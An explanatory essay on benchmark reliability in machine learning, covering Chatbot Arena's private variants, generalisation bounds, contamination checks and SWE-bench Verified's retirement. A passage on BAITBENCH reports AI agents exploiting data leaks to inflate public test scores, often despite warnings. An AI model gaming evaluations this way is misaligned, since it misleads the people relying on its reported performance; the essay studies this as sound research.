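These explanations are compatible, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. They all depend on researchers behaving in ordinary ways, so none would protect a test set from someone who used the majority-vote attack.

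### Rankings that carry over

The new ImageNet images came from the same website as the old ones and showed the same 1,000 kinds of object. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) made a much bigger change. They built a dataset at ImageNet's scale, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, but made it as different as they could in other ways. They took the images from a huge crawl of the web, chose classes that ImageNet does not contain, and assigned images to classes by comparing captions with dictionary definitions. No person checked the labels, so many are wrong.

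Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine network designs from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet to recent ones, with the same tuning budget for each. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the ranking was identical. The relative improvements from one design to the next were also similar. This is strong evidence that ImageNet led researchers to designs that are better at classifying images in general. But they chose designs that each marked a notable change, and the ranking of such designs is more likely to hold than that of designs with similar accuracy. They mention earlier work in which the rankings of models trained on smaller and older datasets were less consistent.

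Hardt draws on results like these to argue that model rankings carry over to other datasets but absolute scores do not. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt recalls that statisticians advised researchers to lock test sets in a vault, but researchers put them on the internet. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they worked despite this.

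Hardt does not think the thesis holds for language models as they are tested now. When models are trained on different data, a weaker one can rank higher because it was better prepared for the test. Many benchmarks combine a range of tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models can then change the order at the top. Models are also becoming as good as the people and programs that grade them, which makes reliable grades harder to get.

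### Reporting the best of many private variants

Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of chatbots, shows how selection can inflate a score even without a fixed test set. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores, and the larger the gap between two models' scores, the more likely the higher-scoring model is to win. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

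*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased model variants on Chatbot Arena and published the score of only one. Meta had 27 private variants there in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Several members of Singh's team work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site.

Picking the best of N variants inflates the score even if all N are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus some luck, and the highest of them probably had good luck. Singh and colleagues write this as

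E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂_k],

where β̂_k is the measured score of variant k and E means the average over many repetitions. If luck follows a bell curve and the standard error is 10 points, the best of two identical variants will score about 6 points too high on average. The best of 10 will be about 15 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20.

To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

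LMArena, which runs the site, disputed several of these findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only its best score is selecting for that noise.

LMArena's objection to the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from LMArena's side, argues that the simulation combines the gain from choosing a better variant, which is legitimate, with the gain from luck, which is a bias. In LMArena's own simulation, luck added about 11 points after 50 variants with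 3,000 votes each. Fewer votes would make that gain larger, and the scores of the two Aya copies had margins of error of about 20 points either way.

LMArena adds that the bias fades as new votes come in after a model's release. If a company had tested more than 10 variants at once, LMArena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. Counting only the votes cast after the company chose which variant to release would remove the bias, much as Kaggle's private test does.

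Companies that test more would still have an advantage. A company with 27 attempts is more likely than a rival with one to find a variant that truly wins more votes on the site, and that variant may be no better at other work. LMArena says that any developer may test several variants and that its policy has been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs in the period they studied. The blogger Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first replies avoided the main issue, that companies could hide their lower scores.

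Private testing also gives a company more of the site's prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in one model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. The experiment still shows that training on similar prompts can raise a score considerably, even if the model has never seen the test questions.

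## What theory can say about generalisation without a test

Theorists have long wanted a guarantee of generalisation that needs only the model and its training examples. Such a guarantee might also explain why a network generalises, which a test score cannot do. The classical guarantees proved useless for deep networks. Newer ones give meaningful figures even for some large language models, but they are far less precise than a test.

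### The case against large models

The classical guarantees use the union bound, which also limits the effect of luck when someone scores many models on one test set. Training picks a model because it fits the training data, so theorists apply the bound to every model that training could have picked. If H is a finite collection of these models, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model f in H satisfies

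R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √((log|H| + log(1/δ))/(2n)).

As before, R̂(f) is the training error and R(f) is the expected error on new examples. Here n is the number of training examples, |H| is the number of models in the collection, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. A guarantee that covers all the models at once is called uniform convergence.

The term log|H| measures capacity, or how flexible the collection is. For infinite collections, theorists often use the VC dimension, the largest number of points to which the models can give every possible combination of two labels. Straight lines in a plane can split three points in every way but never four, so their VC dimension is three. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that uniform convergence holds for every possible source only if capacity is finite, and that the guarantee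 is stronger when capacity is lower. Capacity need not match the number of parameters. For example, the family of curves sin(αx) has one parameter but an infinite VC dimension.

This theory supported the standard advice to choose a model flexible enough to capture the pattern in the data but not flexible enough to fit the noise. Deep networks are flexible enough to fit the noise. For a network with 1.65 million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, and 50,000 training images, the square-root term in the bound is about 19. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, and theorists call such a bound vacuous.

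### Networks that memorise random labels

An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) makes it unlikely that training reaches only a small, simple part of H. If it did, a bound for that part might be tight even when the bound for all of H is vacuous. Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones and trained the same networks again with the same settings.

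| Network | Parameters | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | True | 100% | 76.07% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | Random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | True | 100% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | Random | 99.34% | 10.61% |

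Random labels have no relation to the images, so test accuracy fell to the 10% expected from guessing. The networks still memorised nearly all 50,000 labels, and training took only modestly longer. On ImageNet, a larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million random labels.

The capacity bound depends on the collection of models and the number of examples, but not on whether the labels are true. With random labels, Inception's gap between training and test error was about 90 points, so any valid bound for that collection must be at least that large. The same bound applies to the true labels, where the gap was only 14 points. Narrowing the collection to networks that training can reach doesn't help, because training also reached the network that memorised the random labels.

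Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can memorise any labels for n examples, where d is the number of input values per example. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 parameters, a sixteenth as many as Inception had.

Developers often use regularisers, techniques that discourage a network from fitting noise, such as penalising large weights or randomly cropping the images. Removing these two lowered Inception's test accuracy on true labels only from 89.05% to 85.75%, so they helped, but most of the network's ability to generalise came from something else.

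### Beyond a perfect fit

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described double descent, a pattern that can appear as a model grows past the size at which it fits its training data perfectly. As Sterkenburg and colleagues summarise it, test error falls at first, then rises as the model approaches that size, as the classical advice would suggest. Beyond that size it falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. A model that is only just large enough has very few ways to fit every example, noise included, and they tend to be erratic, whereas a much larger model has many, some of them smooth.

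*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces double descent back to at least 1989 and reproduces it with a linear model, so it isn't specific to deep learning. It is also a poor guide to current systems. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, possibly because common practices such as stopping training early remove it. Double descent shows that a model can fit its training data perfectly and still generalise well, but a developer can't use it to predict how well a particular network will generalise.

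It also doesn't explain why training finds one of the smooth solutions. Part of the answer may be implicit bias, an unintended tendency of the training method to find some solutions rather than others. Suppose a model's output is w₁ + w₂ and its only training example requires an output of 2. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (101, −99) all fit perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, changes both weights equally here, so if it starts from (0, 0), it ends at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Zhang and colleagues show that the usual version of gradient descent is biased towards small weights in linear models generally.

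Deep networks are harder to analyse. Simon, Kunin and colleagues report in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that deep networks often learn simple functions before complex ones, but that researchers have described this preference precisely only in special cases. Wilson doubts that gradient descent is essential to the preference. In one experiment Wilson cites, researchers drew weights at random until they found a set with low training loss, and the resulting networks generalised competitively with trained ones. The full title of *Deep lifts* (2026) similarly states that networks can generalise "even with the dumbest optimizer". If this is right, much of the preference for simple solutions comes from the network's design, which may make simple solutions occupy far more of the space of possible weights than complex ones.

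### Limits of uniform convergence

Some theorists tried to rescue uniform convergence by applying it only to the networks that such preferences select. Noisy labels are one obstacle. Suppose 10% of the labels from some source are wrong at random, so that even the best possible model has an error rate of 10%. A network that fits every training label has a training error of zero, so its test error is at least 10 points higher, however much data it trains on. Uniform convergence would require this gap to shrink towards zero.

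Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter found a more general obstacle in 2019. They constructed cases in which models trained by gradient descent had a test error close to zero, but uniform convergence could guarantee only an error close to 100%, even when applied only to models that gradient descent would produce. They also found that some published bounds got worse as the training set grew. Uniform convergence may still work for some practical networks, since the proofs concern specially constructed cases, but taking account of implicit bias is not enough to make it work in general.

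The same year, Yiding Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image networks with different settings and checked whether any of over 40 proposed measures tracked the generalisation gap. Several measures based on the size of the weights did badly. Measures of sharpness, meaning how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly, were among the more promising. But two networks that compute the same function can differ in sharpness. In many networks, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next changes the sharpness but leaves every output the same. Wilson therefore treats sharpness as a useful clue, not a guarantee.

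### Bounds based on compression

PAC-Bayes bounds, which date from the late 1990s, avoid treating all possible models alike. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before looking at the data, the theorist gives every model h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to no more than 1. In the simplest version, which Wilson groups with PAC-Bayes, the following then holds for all models with probability at least 1 − δ:

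R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ))/(2n)).

If every model has the same weight, 1/|H|, this becomes the capacity bound, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out. With unequal weights, the penalty depends on the model that training found, not on every model it could have found.

One practical way to choose the weights is by file size. A model that compresses to C bits gets a weight of roughly 2^(−C), so log(1/P(h)) is about 0.69C. There are few short files, so it is unlikely that any of them fits a large training set by luck.

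This version of the bound can distinguish the two CIFAR-10 runs. Recording 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that has memorised them cannot normally be compressed below that size. The penalty is then about 107 points, which makes the bound vacuous, as it should be for random labels. A network that has learned a real pattern may be compressed much further.

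The network has to compress a great deal, though. For a penalty of 10 points with 50,000 images, the compressed file can be no longer than about 1,400 bits, or 180 bytes. Researchers have therefore trained image networks specifically to keep this file tiny. Wilson cites a 2022 result showing, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. This guarantee requires only training data, but 10,000 held-out images would measure the error to within about a point.

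### Bounds for language models

Language models have far more parameters, but they also have far more training data. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) calculated the first non-vacuous bounds for them in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They treated each document as one example and trained heavily compressed versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. For the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, their best bound on the error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) was 96.41%, compared with 99.99% for guessing. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text, and the bound for the ordinary version was vacuous.

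A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted individual tokens instead of documents. This gave them so many examples that they could bound Meta's LLaMA2 models without retraining them. A rough calculation for the smallest one, with 7 billion parameters, shows how the bound works:

1. At 2 bits per parameter, the model takes up about 14 billion bits.
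2. Multiplying by 0.69 gives a log(1/P(h)) of about 9.7 billion.
3. The text contains 1.2 trillion tokens. Dividing 9.7 billion by twice that number gives 0.0040, and the square root is 0.064, a penalty of about 6 points.
4. The published bound is 47.5%, so the compressed model's measured error on the text must be about 41%.

The same arithmetic splits the bounds for the larger models:

| Model | Published bound | Approximate penalty | Approximate measured error |
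|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 47.50% | 6 points | 41% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 47.85% | 9 points | 39% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 58.26% | 20 points | 38% |

The larger models predict the text better but have worse guarantees, because their files are longer. Anyone who used these bounds to choose a model would pick the weakest of the three. In the earlier GPT-2 experiments, however, bounds on a different measure of loss improved slightly with more parameters.

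Counting tokens also narrows what the guarantee covers. Because tokens depend on those before them, Lotfi and colleagues used a theorem about sequences that allows for this dependence. The resulting bound limits the average error on newly drawn next tokens for contexts already in the text, but does not cover new contexts. They argue that the bounded quantity is still informative, because an estimate of it correlated closely with the accuracy of GPT-2 models of different sizes on other tasks. That evidence is useful, but it comes from one family of models and is not part of the guarantee. A bound on next-token errors also does not limit how often a model answers a medical question incorrectly.

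### Whether the old theory was enough

Wilson argues from results like these that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He prefers to allow complicated models but favour simpler ones, which he calls a soft inductive bias, rather than follow the classical advice to forbid complicated models. His example is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150 and a penalty that grows with the power. Like deep networks, it can memorise pure noise and still generalise when there is a pattern to find, so it fits a straight line if the data lie on one. A Gaussian process, a much older kind of model, also reproduces the results of the experiments with partly random CIFAR-10 labels.

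These examples show that a model can memorise noise and still generalise well, and that neither behaviour is unique to deep learning. They don't show that a deep network succeeds for the same reason as the polynomial, whose preference for low powers Wilson built in by hand.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that a model's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. A file format that gives one network a short description can give another a long one. A compression bound is tight only if the networks that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen format. Whether they do depends on the data, and the theorem does not establish it. They also cite work in which a preference for simple functions suited image classification but not some other tasks, such as learning from tabular data.

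Both sides are partly right. The bound holds for any source of data if the file format is fixed in advance, so it does certify a network that fits and compresses well. But it can't be used to predict whether training will find such a network. Wilson cites evidence that both neural networks and real-world data favour patterns with short descriptions, but acknowledges that it is an open question why larger networks seem to favour them more strongly.

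### Alchemy, engineering and prediction

The gap between theory and practice caused a public argument in December 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht, one of the researchers behind the random-label experiment, had won an award for a ten-year-old paper. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that he meant researchers were relying on more and more tricks that worked well but that they barely understood. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht wrote that they did not mean the word as an insult.

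Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, found Ali Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy both insulting and wrong. His reply, *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope preceded optics, and the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. He compared using only methods that theory already explained to looking for lost car keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi answered that more mathematics for its own sake would not help. He said newcomers needed simple experiments and simple theorems that made the experts' insights easy to share.

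Theory has since produced some results of this kind. The most useful concerns the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The best rate normally changes as a network gets wider, and searching for it on a large model takes a lot of compute. An analysis of very wide networks showed how to scale the settings with width so that the best rate stays nearly the same, which lets developers find it on a small model and use it on a large one. Simon and colleagues count this among the clearest practical successes of theory, although the analysis does not fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

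Another result predicts how sharp the loss becomes during training, where sharpness is the largest curvature in any direction. Near a minimum, in a direction with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. In experiments that used the whole training set at every step, sharpness typically rose to about 2/η and stayed near it. Later work explained why training stays near this limit instead of diverging.

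Both predictions concern training rather than the error on new data. Theorists can accurately predict test error for simplified networks whose internal features barely change during training, but practical networks owe much of their success to learning new features. For large language models, the loss falls in a regular way as developers add data and computation, but no theory reliably predicts how fast. Simon and colleagues write that training and using large models "remains more alchemy than science", although they are optimistic about theory.

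LeCun was right that engineers did not need to wait for theory, because language models that learn tasks from a few examples in their input came mostly from trial and error at larger scale. Rahimi and Recht's description of the field was also accurate, and still is. The learning-rate result supports their request for simple theorems, since it replaced a compute-intensive search with a rule that developers can apply.

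### Different data and new tasks

The bounds also assume that new examples come from the same source as the training examples or, for the token bounds, that new tokens appear in the same contexts. More compression or more data cannot remove this assumption. If the source changes, R(h) no longer measures error on the data the model receives. A LeNet-5 trained only on digits written by Census Bureau employees could have an excellent bound and still misread the handwriting of high school students.

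Theorists can extend a guarantee to a second source of data if they know how much it differs from the first, but this is usually unknown in advance. Wilson reports meaningful bounds for networks applied to problems and types of data other than those they first learned. But calculating these bounds still requires an error rate measured on examples of the new problem, so they cannot cover a task that nobody has yet thought of. Lotfi and colleagues left learning from examples in the input, and generalisation beyond the training distribution, to future work. Finding out whether a LeNet-5 trained on the employees' digits can read the students' digits therefore still requires testing it on some of them.

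## Checking whether a model has already seen the test

Testing a LeNet-5 on the students' digits is informative only if it wasn't trained on them. Anyone can check this against the list of its 60,000 training images, but contamination is much harder to rule out for a language model whose developer keeps the training data secret.

### How test information reaches a model

The simplest way for a model to have seen a test is for its training data to contain exact copies of the questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose makers publish that data. One dataset contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported results. The team had screened its data for such copies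 but missed these, and has since fixed the error.

A paraphrase can help a model as much as an exact copy. "A florist cuts 24 roses, sells a third of them and cuts 10 more" shares hardly any wording with the baker problem, but a model that learns to solve one can solve the other. Spiesberger and colleagues call such pairs semantic duplicates and training on them soft contamination. To find them, they used a program that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, then had a language model judge the closest matches. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems.

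The CodeForces figure is less certain. A manual check found that the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs, and one mistake among hundreds of matches is enough to count a problem as contaminated. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs to reduce this risk. The figure could also be too low, because the judge missed some real duplicates and the search covered only 1% of the pretraining data.

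Information can also leak when related examples appear in both the training and test sets. Suppose a company wants to predict how much its customers will spend, and splits its sales records at random. Most customers will then have records in both sets. A model can do well on the test by using what each customer spent before, but it will do worse on customers who aren't in the training set.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, tested whether AI agents exploit leaks like this when they build predictive models. In one of their three tasks, the number to predict for an example from entity e (a customer, say) is

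y = β·x + b_e + noise,

where x is a list of 50 measurements, β·x is a pattern that an honest model can learn, and b_e is an offset that has nothing to do with the measurements. An agent can estimate b_e only from other examples of the same entity. In another task, each test example has near-copies in the training data with the same answer. The last task has labels decided by coin flips, so the only way to score consistently above 50% is to use the test labels or keep adjusting the predictions to the score. This is the route that the majority-vote attack on leaderboards exploits.

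The agents could see their public test score, and a hidden test without the leak showed whether their gains were real. Judges classified 57.1% of the final solutions from seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, as exploiting the leak. The rate was 82.5% on the entity task, 72.5% on the near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips. A warning against such shortcuts lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

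It is debatable whether using the entity offsets is cheating when the agents get no warning, because they were told to improve the public score and a company may want predictions for existing customers. The warning makes that defence much weaker. In both cases, the public score overstates how well the solution would work on new entities.

The remaining route is training on the same type of task, such as other school word problems or multiple-choice questions. This can raise a score without any test question leaking, so most contamination checks miss it.

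### Searching for overlapping text

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for passages that match test questions. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words, and for GPT-4, shared strings of 50 characters. These searches can catch exact copies and lightly edited ones. They require access to the training data, so outsiders cannot run them on most commercial models.

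These methods also miss most paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published methods to the semantic duplicates they had found. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them, and all the methods together removed 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP ones.

To measure how much such duplicates raise scores, the team trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark for which they had found no duplicates in the model's data. Its accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on that half, and by the same amount on the half it had not seen in any form. Training on exact copies had a similar effect. Accuracy on a related benchmark of detective stories did not change, but this is weak evidence that the skill failed to transfer, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those stories throughout.

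A second experiment used a more realistic rate of duplication, estimated from MBPP, with four duplicates of each question in 10,000 training examples. This raised accuracy on unseen MuSR questions by 10 to 11 points over training without duplicates, for Olmo 3 and the newer Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. The rate was realistic for each question, but the team duplicated 125 questions at once, so 5% of the training examples resembled MuSR.

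These gains are a form of generalisation to new questions from the same benchmark, though they can extend to another benchmark. MBPP duplicates raised accuracy on HumanEval, also a programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

### Writing new questions

Testing a model on questions written after its training data ends can rule out exact copies without access to the data, but some of those questions may be old problems reworded. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates, so a new easy problem may well have an old equivalent. The method also depends on knowing the correct cut-off date, including for any later fine-tuning, and new questions are needed once developers train on more recent data. If scores fall on the new questions, evaluators still have to show that the questions aren't simply harder.

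Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) dealt with this last problem in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by creating a parallel version of GSM8K, called GSM1k, which they kept private. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and, without help from a language model, wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Other people then solved each problem independently. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks, and the team kept 1,205 whose answers were similar in size to GSM8K's.

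Several comparisons suggest that GSM8K and GSM1k were about equally hard. People who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem from a group of five succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Other volunteers solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained on data from before GSM8K, also each did about equally well on both sets.

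Some models from 2024 and earlier scored lower on the new problems, by up to 8 points. The Phi and Mistral families did so at almost every size. With sets this large, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of more than about 3 points for a model that scores around 85%, so the largest drops were real. But the leading models of the time, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems, so it had not just memorised answers.

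Contamination explains only part of the gap. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a sign that they may have trained on it, tended to drop more, but the relationship was loose. One model with a large drop assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with feedback on solution steps, which may have carried information about GSM8K's solutions. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their published training data and showed almost no drop. Finding a few test problems in the training data, or none, is therefore not enough to tell whether a score is inflated.

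A parallel test can show that a model depends on particular questions, but not whether it has practised the task in general, because a model trained on many other school problems will do well on both versions. The test also becomes outdated once it is published, because later models can be trained on it. The team promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest.

### Changing the names and numbers

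Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates. A template of the baker problem would make the baker, the rolls and the numbers variables, and require the first number to be divisible by three. The team generated 50 versions of each template, which gave 50 sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models on them.

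The gap between a model's best and worst scores across the sets was more than 12 points for Google's Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Chance alone could produce gaps this large. If a model makes a random slip on one question in five, the standard error of its score on 100 questions is 4 points, and its best and worst scores on 50 such sets will typically be about 18 points apart.

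The direction of the changes is better evidence of contamination. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was towards the high end of the model's scores on the altered sets. Contamination could explain this, but the original questions may also have been slightly easier, which would raise every model's score on them. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the new numbers close to the original range to make this less likely. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

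Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant details, as if the baker problem mentioned that five of the rolls were slightly small. Performance fell by up to 65%. They suspected that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. Failing to ignore irrelevant details is a real weakness, but it is not a sign of contamination, since a model that had never seen GSM8K could also subtract the five small rolls.

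These results come from 2024 models and are weak evidence about current ones. GPT-4o's drop on the altered questions was already negligible, and by June 2024 the best models scored above 95% on GSM8K, which leaves little room for a gap between old and new questions. To look for contamination in newer models, researchers have had to use harder tests.

### Giving every model the same preparation

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) addresses a problem that the other checks miss. The paper defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the evaluation during training. For example, developers may add question-and-answer data to pretraining or choose their mix of training text by its effect on benchmark scores.

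They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention such practices around then. To compare newer and older models that had used the same amount of computation, they fitted the equation

A = α·max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε.

Here A is accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, r is the accuracy from guessing, and ε is random noise. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches c_e, then rises at a rate of α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of the newer models. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

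They then fine-tuned every model on the same data and tested it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks' training sets, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the newer models' advantage almost disappeared.

Two further experiments support the explanation that the newer models did better because they had more practice. In one, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave this practice to some copies of the older models but not others, which produced a gap much like the original one between newer and older models. In the other, they changed the format of two benchmarks, HellaSwag and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (not related to ARC-AGI). The usual format gives the model only the question and takes the option it rates as the most likely continuation as its answer. Newer models had almost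 no advantage in this format, but led by more than 11 points when the options appeared as a multiple-choice list.

| Comparison | Gap before equal fine-tuning | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with and without practice, MMLU | 8.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Older models with and without practice, GSM8K | 22.3 points | 0.6 points |
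| Newer and older models, AI2 Reasoning Challenge as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| Newer and older models, HellaSwag as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

On MMLU itself, the newer models' lead shrank to 0.8 points when the list of options was removed. Memorising the questions would probably have helped in either format, so the newer models seem to have been better at multiple choice rather than more knowledgeable.

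Practice also affected rankings. Before the adjustment, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models outperformed Meta's Llama 2 models with the same amount of computation, and the older Pythia models did no better than guessing. After the adjustment, all three families followed nearly the same curve.

Researchers call abilities emergent when they seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Practice also made this jump more gradual on MMLU. Without it, older models rose above chance only at about 10²² operations of pretraining, roughly the scale of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After practice on 64,000 examples, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly the scale of one with 410 million. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of computation then explained 95% of the variation, up from 63%. At least part of the sudden jump on MMLU therefore came from learning the format, although the wider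 dispute over emergent abilities involves other tasks and explanations.

The adjustment shows what models can do after the same preparation, but someone who uses a model as it comes cares about what it can do already. It also requires permission to fine-tune the model and suitable practice data. And a newer model can still be an improvement when it only matches an older one's accuracy for the same computation. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters roughly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion, for similar pretraining computation, and the smaller model needs much less computation to run.

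*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning by comparing base models with versions fine-tuned to reason better. The fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 points, but the lead almost disappeared once the base models had become familiar with the task through reinforcement learning at test time. Some models trained on a stronger model's answers kept an advantage, so not all the gains from fine-tuning came from familiarity.

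### Cheating or preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider training on the test task to be cheating. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, but the organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became normal. They think it is futile to forbid training on the test task when nobody can reliably detect it, and would rather give every model the same training on the task.

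Spiesberger and colleagues consider the broader defence that training models on all common tasks can make them useful, whether or not they generalise further. They accept this as a reasonable goal, but want developers to acknowledge that the usual assumption of separate training and test data no longer holds.

Whether it is legitimate to train a model on questions like those in the test depends on what the developer claims. Training on thousands of tax questions is a sensible way to make a model good at them, and a high score on new tax questions is fair evidence that the training worked, though not that the model reasons better in general. Training on the test questions themselves weakens the evidence that the model is even good at tax questions. Training on paraphrases of the test questions falls between these two cases, and a developer who generates millions of practice problems may produce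 some paraphrases by accident.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming, had problems with contamination and scoring. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, uses bugs that people had already fixed in 12 public Python projects. A model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix. Its solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests for the bug and breaks nothing else.

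Some of SWE-bench's task descriptions were too vague, and some of its tests rejected correct solutions. In 2024 OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, three per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group blocks internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the fix. This stops an agent from looking up the answer during the test, but it can't remove what a model learned in training.

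OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. At least six engineers had examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. One task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", which its description never mentioned. Another task's description covered one bug, but its tests checked for three.

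OpenAI picked tasks that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% error rate is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of the 138 tasks is 82, or 16.4% of the full 500, well above the 5–10% error rate Epoch AI had estimated earlier. If a model could solve none of those 82 without having seen the benchmark, its highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

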